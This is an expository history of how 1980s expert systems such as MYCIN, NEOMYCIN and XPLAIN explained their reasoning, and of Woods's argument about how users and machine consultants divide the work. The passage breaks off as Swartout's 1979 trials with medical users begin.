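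Recording the order explicitly doesn't solve the problem either. Davis had given MYCIN meta-rules, which are rules about which rules to try first. For a pelvic abscess, one meta-rule put rules that mention Enterobacteriaceae before rules that mention gram-positive rods. Clancey objected that the meta-rule leaves out the reason for this order, which is that doctors should consider common causes first. A student could memorise the meta-rule and still not know what to do about an abscess anywhere else.

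### Why a child should not take tetracycline

Clancey had begun to worry about the reasons missing from MYCIN's rules well before GUIDON. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) recalls an essay he wrote in April 1975, a few months after joining the MYCIN project, on why one short rule was so difficult to understand. The rule, in its 1983 wording, was that if a patient is less than eight years old, MYCIN should not prescribe the antibiotic tetracycline. Clancey knew what all the words meant but could not see why the rule was correct.

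The missing reason is a chain of four steps:

1. In a young child, the drug binds to growing bones and teeth, a process called chelation.
2. The binding permanently discolours the teeth.
3. Discoloured teeth are an undesirable change in the body.
4. Therefore the doctor should not give the drug.

The first two steps are biology, and the third is a value judgement that carries little weight if the child might die. A doctor who knows the chain can deliberately break the rule when tetracycline is the only drug that would save the patient. The printed rule alone doesn't show whether it protects the child's life or only the appearance of the child's teeth. As with the freezer in the unheated garage, knowing the justification helps people tell when the rule applies.

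Clancey adds a case in which the usual associations failed. People normally caught *Coccidioides* meningitis by going to California's San Joaquin Valley, but it turned up in San Francisco Bay Area patients who had not made the trip, because freak winds had carried the organisms to them. A person who understands how the infection spreads can make sense of this, but MYCIN's rules contained nothing it could use to do so.

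The experts did not necessarily know these chains. Clancey found that physicians often could not say why a rule they followed was correct, or answered so slowly and tentatively that they were evidently not recalling steps they had consciously taken. They did not need to think about chelation, because it works the same way in every child. A trace can therefore record everything MYCIN did, and most of what the expert does, without containing a justification. To add one, the builders must let the explanation differ from the system's reasoning.

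### Four kinds of reason

Clancey sorted the justifications for MYCIN's rules into four kinds.

| Kind of rule | What makes it sound | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | The properties of a class | A gram-negative, anaerobic rod may be *Bacteroides* (.6) |
| Causal | A process that links the condition to the conclusion | Steroids leave a patient open to certain bacteria |
| World fact | Common knowledge about people and society | A male patient is not pregnant |
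| Domain fact | A medical definition | A drug taken by mouth that the gut absorbs poorly was not administered adequately |

For every kind of rule except the causal, it is usually enough to state the property, fact or definition. Causal rules are harder because most of MYCIN's describe complications, where doctors know what leads to what but don't understand the conditions under which it happens. Even the best expert may have no full mechanism to offer. The certainty factors in these rules combine the strength of the evidence with a judgement about how important it is to consider the disease when choosing a treatment, so a student who reads the .4 in RULE543 as a measure of likelihood may misunderstand it.

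A second difficulty is that a causal explanation has no natural end. The chain for tetracycline omits how chelation occurs and which molecules take part, and a few more questions lead into the theory of chemical bonds. Yet nobody asks why people dislike black teeth, because that step is already familiar. Clancey concluded that an explanation satisfies people when it reaches something they already know. Its proper depth therefore depends on what the listener knows and wants to do, and the rule contains neither piece of information.

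Explanations of this sort often give a broader idea rather than finer detail. MYCIN's rule about protein in the spinal fluid is a table of five ranges with 18 certainty factors. An expert summarized it by saying that a value under 40 suggests a virus and a value over 100 suggests bacteria, fungi or tuberculosis. When asked to go further, the expert said that low values suggest an acute process and high values a severe or long one, and finally that infection in the membranes stimulates protein production. Each statement is less precise than the one before and easier to remember.

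But a reason that helps memory may not be true. Teachers had long told medical students that bacteria eat glucose, which helped the students remember that low glucose in the spinal fluid is a sign of bacterial meningitis. Biological research discredited this explanation, but Clancey still considered it a useful memory aid. It is much less useful to a doctor deciding whether an unusual patient is an exception, because exceptions depend on the real mechanism.

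Clancey wrote a small program to test whether a general account of infection could explain MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis. The program removed a rule's context and screening clauses, which usually left one condition, and related that condition to a standard sequence in which an organism enters the body, travels to a site, multiplies and causes symptoms. For the rule about alcoholism, it explained that drinking lets organisms from the mouth and throat reach the lungs, and that an alcoholic is a compromised host. This is a far better explanation than the original rule, but the reader still needs to know that *Diplococcus* normally lives in the mouth and throat and can travel in the blood from the lungs to the brain's membranes. A medical student may well know both facts, but Clancey reports no trial with students, so how much the explanations helped is unknown.

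### Why not put the reasons into the rules?

Clancey argued that adding the missing causal steps to the rules would make MYCIN worse at diagnosis. A doctor can rarely observe how an organism entered the body or which route it took, and usually infers both after identifying the disease. A program that had to establish each step before going on to the next would get stuck. Experts work mostly from direct associations between findings and diseases, and reason about causes when something is odd or when they want to check that a diagnosis fits.

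He therefore thought builders could take two of the missing layers, strategy and structure, out of the rules and state them once, separately, but would have to store support knowledge alongside the rules, even though it partly duplicates them. In NEOMYCIN, the redesign that followed, he concentrated on strategy and structure, partly because they seemed limited enough to explore thoroughly, unlike what he called the "bottomless pit of support explanations".

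Clancey's argument rests on a close reading of one rule base, MYCIN's, and on the trouble GUIDON had with it. This is good evidence of what MYCIN's traces lacked, but weaker evidence that supplying the missing layers would make anyone a better doctor. Clancey also applied his scheme to several other expert systems and found that none of them represented support knowledge either.

### What Clancey changed in 1993

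In his 1993 notes, Clancey withdrew part of this. He had thought of support knowledge as objective documentation of why a rule is correct. He now called a justification a design rationale, a reason people give for building the model one way rather than another. It should include what was wrong with the previous version, given how people had used it. He also thought people could produce any number of rationalisations for or against a rule as circumstances changed.

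On this view, a note on the tetracycline rule would describe more than chelation. It might record that an earlier version of the program had recommended the drug for small children, that doctors objected because of the children's teeth, and that nobody had considered a case with no alternative drug. Such a record would help whoever revises the rule next. GUIDON already had a modest version of this. Its entry for a rule about burns included the physician who wrote it, the date of the last change, a reference to a medical article and a paragraph of justification. XPLAIN, another program of the 1980s, kept design reasons automatically.

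Clancey also came to think that the engineers and physicians had been building new models together, and that users already had knowledge of their own, which the group had considered incomplete and naive. He rejected the project's assumption that experts had finished knowledge in their heads and that engineers, whom he compared to priests handing down commandments, wrote it down for users to receive.

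Much of the original argument survives. Clancey wrote that the framework of strategy, structure and support "holds up", though he now described strategy as general rather than independent of the subject. His observations about clause order and screening clauses concern what is in the rules, and don't depend on any theory of what a justification is. The tetracycline example also survives, with a qualification. Whether the drug discolours growing teeth is a question of fact, whatever the history of the rule. But how much discoloured teeth should count against the drug's benefits depends on the patient and the alternatives, and Clancey's later view fits that judgement much better. He gave up the hope that builders could fully explain the rules by attaching the one true reason to each.

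He also said that if he had thought this way in 1975, he would have given students MYCIN itself before building any tutor, along with some cases that showed what it could do. He would then have challenged them to defeat it by finding new cases in the clinic that it got wrong and explaining why it failed.

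## Technicians and machine experts: the cognitive engineers' objection

While Clancey asked what MYCIN's explanations lacked, David Woods, a cognitive engineer at the Westinghouse research centre in Pittsburgh, asked whether explaining a finished answer was the right kind of help. In *Cognitive Technologies* (1985), Woods describes a hypothetical computer consultant and works out which jobs it leaves for its user. He treats the user and the consultant as a joint cognitive system, a single problem-solving unit to be judged by its combined performance. He lets readers judge how closely real programs resemble his consultant, but says that builders had made expert systems on this pattern and that commercial pressure favoured more of them.

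### The person as an interface

A session with the consultant goes as follows.

1. The user starts the session.
2. The machine decides what data it needs, and the user supplies them.
3. The machine offers a solution.
4. The user may ask for an explanation, if the machine can give one.
5. The user acts on the solution or overrides it.

A MYCIN consultation fits this outline closely. The designers put most of their effort into the third step and judge the machine by whether its solutions are usually correct, as Yu and colleagues had judged MYCIN's prescriptions. The machine can't examine a patient or open an equipment cabinet, so the designers leave that to the user. In Woods's phrase, they "use the human as an interface between the machine and its environment".

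The user therefore has to gather data and filter out bad solutions. The machine controls the data gathering, and Woods cites research in which this kind of control harmed both the user's performance and that of the whole system. But machine control also has advantages. The experiment in *Real-Time Expert System Interfaces, Cognitive Processes, and Task Performance* supports the principle that the interface should direct operators' attention to where it is most needed. However, operators handled less critical but still important cases better when they chose for themselves where to look.

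The second job is hard because the "solution" is often a list of possible diagnoses with a number beside each. The user has to decide whether to act on the top one, how to allow for the consequences of a mistake, and what to do if several numbers are high or none is. The numbers are usually good only for ranking the diagnoses, although they look like measurements.

Builders tended to treat users' reluctance to accept a machine's solutions as separate from the machine's quality. One proposal for overcoming it was to add useful functions, such as data-entry forms and standard reports, to the same computer system. Another, from a Stanford technical report by Mulsant and Servan-Schreiber, was to let physicians enter the facts they thought important even if the program didn't use them. Woods thought this reluctance was very often a symptom of a bad division of work between person and machine.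 In the machine consultant he describes, explanations mainly justify the machine's solution, so they are another way to get users to accept it.

Some companies had commercial reasons to leave explanations out. Woods had heard developers worry that a series of rule traces would reveal enough for competitors to build a comparable system. Developers of diagnostic programs also sometimes dismissed good explanations because a technician who learned too much from them might leave and compete with the company.

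### The double bind

Whoever uses the consultant remains responsible for the outcome and in principle has the authority to overrule the machine. Woods doubted that people would have this authority in practice, because their only real options are to accept the solution or reject it. He warned that they might always reject the machine's output, perhaps after finding or inventing grounds to call it unreliable. Or they might stop making decisions themselves and follow the machine whatever the circumstances, because the consequences of wrongly overruling it would be too serious for them. He called this the responsibility-authority double bind. Other researchers had already seen it with decision aids that used no AI, and in automated plants whose designers had neglected the operator's new role as a supervisor.

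Suppose an expert system tells a technician to replace a pump's motor, but the technician suspects a valve. If the technician replaces the valve and the pump fails again, the log will record that a person ignored the right answer. This gives the technician a reason to replace the motor regardless of what is wrong with the pump, because if that turns out to be a mistake, the machine will have made it too.

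A good justification of the machine's diagnosis would help here, since it might reveal that the program never took the valve into account. But it would not change who gets blamed for which mistake. It might even make disagreeing riskier, because the technician would now be ignoring a written argument as well as an instruction. Researchers later taught programs to plan follow-up answers, which would give the technician more information about the motor but leave the same choice. The technician lacks a third option, such as testing the valve and having the program continue from the result.

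By contrast, people who refer a problem to a human specialist generally hand over both authority and responsibility for it.

Woods quotes Finegold's account of how the arrangement affected experienced designers of integrated circuits. They could do all the work themselves or leave it to a program. The program might finish with five wires still unconnected, and the designer then had to connect them without knowing why the program had placed everything else where it did. The designer ended up rethinking the whole layout from the beginning.

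There was little research on how well people could filter another decision-maker's solutions, or on whether more explanation helped. Woods suggests that a user might notice that a solution looks odd for that type of problem, or remember that the machine usually goes wrong in such situations. The user can also solve the problem independently and compare answers, but this duplicates the machine's work when the person and the machine could be contributing different knowledge. All these methods take some skill in the subject, and someone who mostly accepts a machine's answers may lose that skill or never acquire it.

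### How good human advisers behave

For a picture of better advice, Woods turned to two studies that Coombs and Alty published in 1980 on the advisory services that universities ran for computer users. In the unsatisfactory sessions, the adviser was in control. The adviser asked for specific information, thought it over and offered a solution, with little indication of how he or she had reached it. This usually solved a problem, but often only the immediate form of it. A user might, for instance, ask how to get more storage and leave with more storage, when the real trouble was a program that saved every file twice. (The example is invented.)

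In the more successful sessions, a specialist in the local machine worked with someone who knew a fair amount about computers and had a job to do. They shared control, worked out together which facts mattered, and used them to define the problem better. Both also went outside their own fields to do so.

Woods rightly calls the parallel with the computer consultant striking, but the users in the better sessions were experienced, and experienced users may get better advice however an adviser behaves. The studies, as Woods reports them, don't separate the effect of shared control from that of the user's knowledge.

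They do show what people wanted to discuss with an adviser. According to Woods, a good adviser can say what would happen if the user took an action, what side effects it would have, how two actions would interact, and what has to be in place beforehand. MYCIN's WHY and HOW commands could answer few such questions about actions the user was considering, because they explained steps the program had already taken.

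Roth, Bennett and Woods (1987), in *Human Interaction with an Intelligent Machine*, studied technicians who were using an expert system to troubleshoot equipment. Woods later cited this work for the view that an "intelligent" machine always creates a joint system in which people and machines divide up the thinking. By then he was also studying cockpits, operating theatres and control rooms. Woods (1994), in *Observations from Studying Cognitive Systems in Context*, lists the questions people most often asked about their automated systems: what is it doing, why is it doing that, what will it do next, and how did we get into this mode? Only the second resembles MYCIN's WHY. People asked these questions while the machine was still working and there was time to step in. Studies of aviation and medicine had found that poor feedback about what the machine was doing contributed to users being surprised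 by it.

### Measuring whether people can tell good advice from bad

Woods proposed using signal detection theory to measure people's filtering. The theory separates sensitivity, which here is the same as discrimination, from the response criterion, which is how much evidence a person needs before accepting a solution, given the consequences of each kind of mistake. A simple acceptance rate mixes the two.

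The usual measure of sensitivity is d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of correct advice that a person accepts, and the false-alarm rate is the share of wrong advice they accept. The function z converts a share into the point on the standard bell curve that has that share of the area to its left, so z(50%) is 0 and z(80%) is about 0.84. Someone who accepts wrong advice as readily as correct advice has a d′ of 0.

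In a hypothetical case, an expert system tells technicians whether a circuit board is faulty, and they either follow its advice or do the opposite. The manufacturer then adds fluent, confident explanations.

| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice accepted | 95% (z = 1.64) | 98% (z = 2.05) |
| Wrong advice accepted | 80% (z = 0.84) | 90% (z = 1.28) |
| d′ | 0.80 | 0.77 |

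If the machine is right 80% of the time, the technicians' overall acceptance rate rises from 92% to 96.4%. Judged by acceptance alone, the explanations would look like a success. But the technicians now catch only one wrong recommendation in ten, where they used to catch one in five. Their d′ has fallen slightly, by an amount probably too small for a real experiment to detect. The larger change is in their criterion, commonly measured as the average of the two z values with the sign reversed, which has gone from −1.24 to −1.67. The lower number means that the explanations have made the technicians readier to accept any recommendation, without making them better at telling right ones from wrong ones.

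The same theory can describe a person and a machine working in series, such as an automatic monitor that raises an alarm and an operator who checks it. Woods and Sorkin found that the pair could do much better or much worse than the machine alone, depending mainly on how readily the machine raised the alarm and on the operator's workload and way of monitoring. Even a sensitive detector quickly loses its value as evidence if it is biased towards or against reporting a fault. Woods concluded that people should treat the machine's output as testimony to weigh with other evidence, and that designers should stop presenting it as a solution to accept or reject.

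### Letting the person go first

One way to do this is to reverse the order of the session. In a critiquing system, the user proposes a plan and the program comments on it. In a 2003 report, DRDC Valcartier, a Canadian defence research centre, says such systems take a description of the problem and the user's partial or final result, and produce a critique of that result.

Woods pointed to two medical examples from 1983. Miller's ATTENDING reviewed an anaesthetist's plan for a patient, and Langlotz and Shortliffe adapted ONCOCIN, Stanford's chemotherapy adviser, to critique a doctor's proposed treatment. Engineers also tried the idea with CRITTER, a program that evaluated digital circuit designs.

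In the pump example, the technician would enter a plan to replace the valve. The program might reply that a faulty valve would not explain the noise from the motor, or that the technician must shut off the supply first. The technician already understands the plan these comments address, and can change part of it in response. The technician also gets regular practice at diagnosis. The technician could still be blamed for ignoring a comment that proves correct, but a comment is easier to check than a whole diagnosis.

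A critic can also work with less knowledge than a program that must solve the whole problem. DRDC Valcartier therefore recommends critics for open-ended fields, where it isn't feasible to give a program all the relevant knowledge, and for users unwilling to hand over decisions. A critic also doesn't have to rely on the user to enter data. Van der Lei showed in work published in 1991 that existing medical records could contain enough information for a program to produce useful critiques.

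Critiquing has disadvantages too. The person has to do the work before getting any help, which is little use to someone who has no idea where to start. Woods was also worried about fixation, in which people settle on one explanation too early and stop considering others. He suspected that a machine with its own solution could make this worse. A critic might also make it worse if it comments only on the details of the user's plan and doesn't raise alternatives.

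The best evidence on critiquing comes from blood banks, where technologists identify the antibodies in a patient's blood. Guerlain, Smith and colleagues (1995), in *The antibody identification assistant (AIDA)*, compared technologists who used a critiquing expert system with others who had no decision support. Across four cases, the group with the critic made significantly fewer misdiagnoses (p < 0.000005). A p-value this small practically rules out chance, but it doesn't measure the size of the improvement. The comparison also doesn't show that critiquing itself caused the improvement, because another kind of competent help might have worked just as well.

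A second experiment deals with that objection. In *Dealing with brittleness in the design of expert systems for immunohematology* (published online in 2020, though the study is older), Guerlain, Smith and colleagues gave each of 32 certified technologists one of two designs. One automatically completed parts of the analysis when the technologist asked it to. The other monitored technologists as they did the analysis themselves and criticised their work. Technologists made 29% more errors with the automatic design than with the critic.

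This result directly supports Woods, because both groups used a computer with some knowledge of the problem and only its role differed. However, this was a pilot study of a single task, and the automatic design completed subtasks on request, so it gave users more control than Woods's consultant would have. The experiment also didn't test whether a better explanation of the automatic results would have eliminated the difference between the groups.

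Woods also favoured other remedies besides critiquing, including graphic displays that help people see the state of a problem for themselves. *How to make automated systems team players* (Christoffersen and Woods, 2002) later set two requirements for any automated partner. People must be able to see what it is doing and will do next, and to redirect it easily when they see a need to.

By 1990 the older arrangement had a mocking name in medicine, as the title of *The Demise of the “Greek Oracle” Model for Medical Diagnostic Systems* (1990) shows.

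### When the machine may do better alone

Woods conceded that a badly designed pairing of person and machine may perform worse than the machine alone. His answer was to redesign the pairing, but his argument can also lead to a conclusion he did not draw, which is that if the machine is accurate enough, it might be simpler to stop having the person filter its output.

The circuit boards show when this would work. Following wrong advice and rejecting correct advice both lead to the wrong action, so we can calculate how often the technicians and the machine together get a board right.

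| Machine alone | With technicians, before explanations | With technicians, after explanations |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 65.0% | 62.8% |
| 80% | 80.0% | 80.4% |
| 95% | 91.3% | 93.6% |

When the machine is right only 60% of the time, the technicians improve on its accuracy, but the persuasive explanations undo nearly half of that improvement. When it is right 95% of the time, the technicians do more harm than good because they reject more correct advice than wrong advice. The explanations then help by making them reject less advice, but the results would be better still if they accepted all of it.

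The break-even point depends on how often the technicians reject wrong advice compared with correct advice. Before the explanations, they reject 20% of wrong advice and 5% of correct advice, a ratio of 4 to 1. They therefore improve on the machine only while it gives fewer than four correct recommendations for each wrong one, an accuracy below 80%. Better discrimination raises this limit. If the technicians rejected half of the wrong advice and still only 5% of the correct advice, their d′ would be 1.64 and they would improve on the machine until its accuracy reached 91%. Justifications would therefore have a practical use if they really do help people recognise exceptions.

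The cost of each kind of mistake also matters. Suppose the technicians overrule the machine only to replace boards it recommended leaving in place, and a missed fault costs ten times as much as a wasted board. At the original rejection rates, keeping the technicians would save money until the machine's accuracy reached about 98%.

The case for removing the person is therefore strongest when the machine's accuracy has been measured on the kind of cases it will handle in use, the consequences of its mistakes are known, and the person has little information that the machine lacks. Woods himself accepted full automation where the problem is that the work takes place somewhere dangerous. Many jobs don't meet these conditions. In *Research Workshop on Expert Judgment, Human Error, and Intelligent Systems*, Silverman wrote that innumerable situations are too ill structured to automate, and that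 most workshop participants had no interest in research on replacing people with software.

With the expert systems of the 1980s, technicians who no longer filtered the machine's diagnoses would often still have had to gather its data. A technician who misheard a noise in the pump would still have given the machine wrong data, but would no longer have had a chance to notice that the resulting diagnosis made no sense. Organisations would also have had to take responsibility away from technicians along with authority, since a technician who can't overrule a diagnosis can't reasonably answer for it. Organisations would still have needed someone with enough practice to take over when the machine failed.

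## NEOMYCIN: explaining the diagnostic strategy

Unlike Woods, who wanted to change who proposes the solution, Clancey kept MYCIN's arrangement, in which the program asks the questions and gives the diagnosis. He tried to build a program that could also explain why it asked each question when it did. He and Reed Letsinger started work on this program, NEOMYCIN, in 1980, as the basis for a new version of the GUIDON tutor. GUIDON had shown that MYCIN's rules mixed medical facts with the plan for using them, so Clancey and Letsinger wrote the plan separately from the facts.

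NEOMYCIN also had to cover more medicine than MYCIN. Clancey and Letsinger (1981) point out that people who consulted MYCIN about meningitis had already thought of it themselves. NEOMYCIN starts earlier, with complaints such as headache and fever that might come from an infection, a tumour or an injury. A program can't work through so many possibilities from the top down, as MYCIN did with its short list, so it needs a strategy for choosing among them.

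### A teacher's advice without the medicine

The strategy came largely from Timothy Beckett, a physician known at Stanford as a good teacher. The researchers gave Beckett cases to diagnose. When Beckett asked for a fact about the patient, they tried to find out why before supplying it, because the fact might suggest a reason that Beckett had not had when asking. They also taped Beckett's classes. In one, Beckett told a student to ask a couple of general questions before "zeroing in". In another, Beckett warned against "leaving out the important things on top", meaning the broad categories of disease.

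This advice contains no medical terms, and Clancey saw that a program could also follow it by keeping the procedure separate from the medical facts. NEOMYCIN's procedure consists of tasks and metarules. A task is something the program is trying to do, such as testing a hypothesis. Each task has a focus, usually a finding or disease, and an ordered list of metarules for carrying it out. A metarule's IF part checks the medical knowledge base and the record of the case so far, and its THEN part starts another task, applies a medical rule or asks the user a question.

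Davis's metarules for MYCIN had named particular bacteria. NEOMYCIN's metarules refer only to general relations, such as one disease being a kind of another or a finding being evidence for a disease. The knowledge base records which diseases and findings are related in these ways. *Strategic Explanations for a Diagnostic Consultation System* (Hasling, Clancey and Rennels, 1983) reports 30 tasks and 74 metarules, none of which mentioned medicine. Clancey's group later adapted the procedure for a program that diagnosed faults in iron castings. Clancey also taught it to research assistants to help them debug software, replacing the question about whether the patient has had surgery with "Has this program been edited since it last worked?"

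### From task to question

Clancey and Letsinger print a detailed trace of NEOMYCIN working on the case of Mike, a four-year-old with double vision, a headache and a stiff neck. The program comes to ask about fever as follows.

1. From the double vision, and from the 13 days that Mike has had neurological symptoms, the program puts two possibilities on its list: chronic meningitis and a mass in the brain.
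2. It starts a task called "group and differentiate", which decides which broad kinds of disease to consider. One metarule for this task applies when a disease is on the list but the program hasn't yet tested the broader categories it belongs to.
3. The knowledge base records that meningitis is a kind of infection. The metarule therefore starts a new task, pursuing a hypothesis, with infection as its focus.
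4. A metarule for the new task looks for findings that would immediately bring the hypothesis to mind. The knowledge base contains such a link between fever and infection.
5. The program asks whether Mike has a fever. The answer is yes, and Rule 423 concludes that there is an infection, with a certainty of .7.

Only the facts about meningitis, infection and fever are medical. With other facts in the knowledge base, the same metarules would produce other questions. Later in the case, the program applies a metarule that is for finding the first step in a disease process, which for an infection is contact with the organism. Because of this metarule, the program asks whether Mike has a risk factor for tuberculosis and, three questions later, whether he has been to an area where the fungus *Coccidioides* is common. The program asks both questions for the same reason, although they look unrelated.

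The program records each task it starts and each metarule that succeeds, along with the focus at the time. Tasks and metarules have English templates, as MYCIN's functions did, and the program fills in the blanks from this record. Hasling and colleagues give an example from a consultation about Mary, a 42-year-old with a headache, a stiff neck and nausea. When the user asks why Mary's fever matters, the program answers that it is trying to decide whether Mary has an infection, and that "fever is strongly associated with infection". The first part of the answer comes from the task and the second from the metarule. Users who say they are experts on the system, not on medicine, see "triggers" instead of "is strongly associated with".

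### Two answers to WHY

Hasling and colleagues compare NEOMYCIN's answers with one of MYCIN's. At question 42 of a consultation, MYCIN asks whether the patient lives in a crowded environment, and the user types WHY. MYCIN replies with Rule 533. It has already established that the infection is bacterial meningitis and that no organisms were visible in the stained sample. Under the rule, crowded living conditions would then be weak evidence (.2) for *Neisseria meningitidis*.

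From this answer, a listener can learn a medical association, its approximate strength, and what a "yes" would do. But, as with the steroids rule, the answer gives no reason for the order of the conditions. A second WHY brings up Rule 92, which covers the whole consultation, from gathering information to choosing drugs. The explanation goes from one bacterium to the entire consultation, with nothing in between about how to narrow down a diagnosis.

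At question 17, NEOMYCIN asks whether Mary has been in hospital recently. If the user types WHY, it replies that it is rounding out its information by looking generally into her medical history, and that "There are unasked general questions that can help us with the diagnosis." If the user types HOW, it adds that it has already put the problem into a broad category, and has confirmed and refined its list of diseases through specific questions. The user learns the stages of a diagnostic interview and which stage this is, and could follow the same stages with a patient who has a different illness.

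NEOMYCIN's explanation for asking about hospital stays doesn't mention any disease, so the listener can't tell what a "yes" would change. It also doesn't say why a hospital stay matters. Clancey gives the reason in a later report, *Acquiring, Representing, and Evaluating a Competence Model of Diagnostic Strategy* (1985). The question brings out all the serious illnesses a patient has had, and if there were none, the doctor can be more confident that the case is typical. The program asks its general questions in the same order in every case, so the listener learns only that this question is on the list and hasn't been asked yet.

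The two questions also differ in kind, since crowding points to one bacterium while a hospital stay could be relevant to many diseases. A closer match for MYCIN's question is NEOMYCIN's question 14, about whether a biopsy has ever found granulomas (small clumps of inflamed tissue). NEOMYCIN explains that it is trying to decide whether Mary has tuberculosis, and that granulomas make tuberculosis more likely. The listener learns both the aim and the medical fact, but not how strong the evidence is.

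### Concrete and abstract explanations

Suppose a doctor wants to know whether a patient is taking penicillin, and begins by asking whether she is taking any medications. Hasling and colleagues describe two ways to explain this question. A concrete explanation refers only to the case: the doctor is asking about medications to find out about penicillin. An abstract explanation states the principle, "I ask a general question before a specific one when possible." They wanted NEOMYCIN to give both together. A student who hears only the concrete explanation has to work out that there is a principle behind it. Once the principle is stated, the student can also apply it elsewhere, for instance by asking about travel in general before travel to a particular region.

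The program doesn't contain the principle's own justification. Clancey explains that starting with the general question saves effort only if the doctor would otherwise ask several specific ones, and if the answer to the general one is often no. A doctor who needs to know only about penicillin should ask about penicillin directly. A student who has learned the principle but not these assumptions may apply it where it wastes time.

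NEOMYCIN's explanations normally refer to the case at hand, but the user can type ABSTRACT to get the general version. When it asks how severe Mary's headache is, the concrete explanation is that severity is a characterizing feature of headache. The abstract version calls severity "a characterizing feature of the recent finding that is currently being considered". This description would apply equally to a cough or a rash, but it is hard to follow without the headache as an example. Beckett's teaching was easier to follow because it kept moving between the general and the concrete. In one class, Beckett told students to ask very general questions, gave a question about medication as an example, and then explained that the answers show how soon the students can focus.

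### Whether the program follows its own account

NEOMYCIN's explanations are accurate because they describe the tasks and metarules that select its questions. A programmer could have written similar explanations by hand and attached them to MYCIN's questions. They would have read just as well, but rule numbers would still have determined much of the order of the questions.

Hasling and colleagues found that NEOMYCIN couldn't properly explain a step when ordinary code took the action, or when one medical rule called another without going through a task. They therefore rewrote two of MYCIN's basic routines, for acquiring data and for applying rules, as tasks and metarules.

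But a complete record can be tedious to read. When asked how it is deciding whether Mary has tuberculosis, the program lists eight steps, and four of them are "thorough consideration" of recent findings. A later version of the explanation program left out tasks that only apply rules. It mentioned tasks that changed the focus, for example from a list of diseases to one of them. Clancey found this a good guide to what was worth explaining.

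Some of NEOMYCIN's strategy was still implicit in 1985. The order of the metarules often matters, but the program doesn't record the reasons for it. When NEOMYCIN tests a hypothesis, it first looks for the findings that suggest the hypothesis most strongly, because these contribute the most weight. It can report that it looked for them first, but not why. In another task, which generates questions when the program has too little information, the order of the metarules is arbitrary. Clancey was adding notes to the model to mark such cases. MYCIN had the same problem on a larger scale, with hundreds of rules compared with NEOMYCIN's 80 or so metarules.

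### What the evaluations found

Clancey's 1985 report evaluates NEOMYCIN as a model of competence, meaning what an expert can do when working carefully, not necessarily what the expert does in each case. He compares the procedure to a grammar. People speak grammatically without consulting the rules, and an experienced doctor may likewise ask questions that fit the procedure without consciously following its steps. A strategic explanation can therefore be faithful to the program without describing what the doctor is thinking.

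The evidence that the model works is limited but favourable. Clancey reports that NEOMYCIN's conclusions were "reasonably close" to MYCIN's on the ten meningitis cases used by Yu and colleagues, but he gives no scores. Clancey and Letsinger had earlier found that preliminary runs gave comparable results with fewer questions.

There is less evidence that the model matches how doctors reason. It is based mainly on one physician, Beckett, although Clancey found that Beckett's best student also followed the procedure. The researchers supplied part of it themselves. Clancey writes that he believed the central search procedure was complete mostly because of mathematical considerations that Beckett never mentioned. When he tried to work out whether the program would always reach the right diagnosis, he found a missing metarule.

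Clancey reports only that a prototype of the explanations used terms "apparently close" to the expert's, and he says he has no "formal, completed experiments" to describe. Hasling and colleagues devote one sentence to "trials", which showed that people need to understand the medical concepts before they can appreciate strategic explanations. They don't say who took part, how many there were or what they did. None of these reports contains a proper user trial of the explanations, so they provide no evidence that the explanations helped doctors judge advice or helped students diagnose. Other researchers later included strategic explanations in experiments with users.

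One of Beckett's classes shows why medical knowledge might matter so much. Students questioning a classmate who was pretending to have a sore throat asked whether gargling helped and whether the pain was worse at certain times of day. Beckett asked how the answers would help them choose between diagnoses. In Clancey's analysis, the students may have been following a sound strategy of getting more detail about a symptom before moving on, but they didn't have the medical knowledge that these details reveal little about the cause of a sore throat.

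### A sound strategy with a false fact

Explaining the strategy can help a user notice that the program has overlooked a possible diagnosis, which a trace of the last rule wouldn't reveal. NEOMYCIN will show which diseases it is considering, so a doctor who knows that it is about to finish its general questions might notice that it has never considered a head injury.

Explaining the strategy doesn't help users spot false facts in the knowledge base. Suppose someone adds a rule that red hair is a strong sign of infection. NEOMYCIN would ask about the colour of Mary's hair, and if the user typed WHY, it would answer that it was trying to decide whether Mary has an infection, and that red hair is strongly associated with infection. Its strategy would be reasonable, and its explanation would accurately report what it had done. Anyone can see this claim is absurd, but a student who read a false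 claim about granulomas in the same format would have no way to tell it was false.

Clancey and Letsinger list justifications for medical rules among the things NEOMYCIN records, but none appear in the WHY answers printed by Hasling and colleagues. The user has to take the medical fact on trust, as with MYCIN's tetracycline rule.

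## XPLAIN: justifying a program from the record of its design

At about the same time, William Swartout was working at M.I.T. on the justifications that NEOMYCIN's answers lacked. He wanted a program that advised on a single family of drugs to justify its steps using what Clancey called support knowledge, without anyone writing each justification by hand.

The drugs were the digitalis glycosides, which strengthen and steady the heartbeat. Swartout (1981) reports in *Producing Explanations and Justifications of Expert Consulting Programs* that a toxic dose is only about twice an effective one, compared with about 20 times for aspirin. He cites studies in which up to 20% of hospital patients on digitalis showed signs of poisoning, and up to 30% of those patients died. Poisoning can also cause an irregular heartbeat, which a doctor may mistake for a sign that the patient needs more of the drug.

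Pauker, Silverman and Gorry, whose 1973 essay had called for programs that explain themselves, built the Digitalis Advisor to help doctors set doses of digitalis. The program reduced the dose for patients who were likely to be unusually sensitive to the drug, then adjusted it after asking how the patient had responded. Swartout later added explanations, which the program produced by translating its own code into English.

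According to the program's explanation of its calcium check, it set the "factor of reduction due to hypercalcemia" to 0.75 if the blood calcium level was above 10 or the patient was receiving calcium through a vein, and to 1.00 otherwise. When it set the factor to 0.75, it also added hypercalcemia (high blood calcium) to its "reasons of reduction". A doctor could guess that 0.75 meant cutting the dose by a quarter, but couldn't learn why calcium matters to someone taking digitalis. If the doctor typed WHY when the program asked for the calcium level, it displayed a message that it was beginning therapy, that one step was to check sensitivities, and that it was now checking sensitivity due to calcium.

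Some of the trace was of no interest to a doctor. After finding that a patient had the thyroid disease myxedema, the program reported four actions. Three only updated its internal lists, and the fourth set another reduction factor to 0.67.

*XPLAIN* (Swartout, 1983) compares the program to a cook who follows a recipe without knowing what the baking powder is for. To write the calcium check, programmers have to know why calcium matters, but the check works just as well if they leave the reason out of the code.

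### What students and fellows asked

In the spring of 1979, Swartout ran informal trials to find out what medical people wanted to know. Medical students and fellows (doctors training in a specialty) used the Digitalis Advisor and asked questions aloud. Swartout answered them himself, and taped and later transcribed the sessions. He found three main kinds of question.

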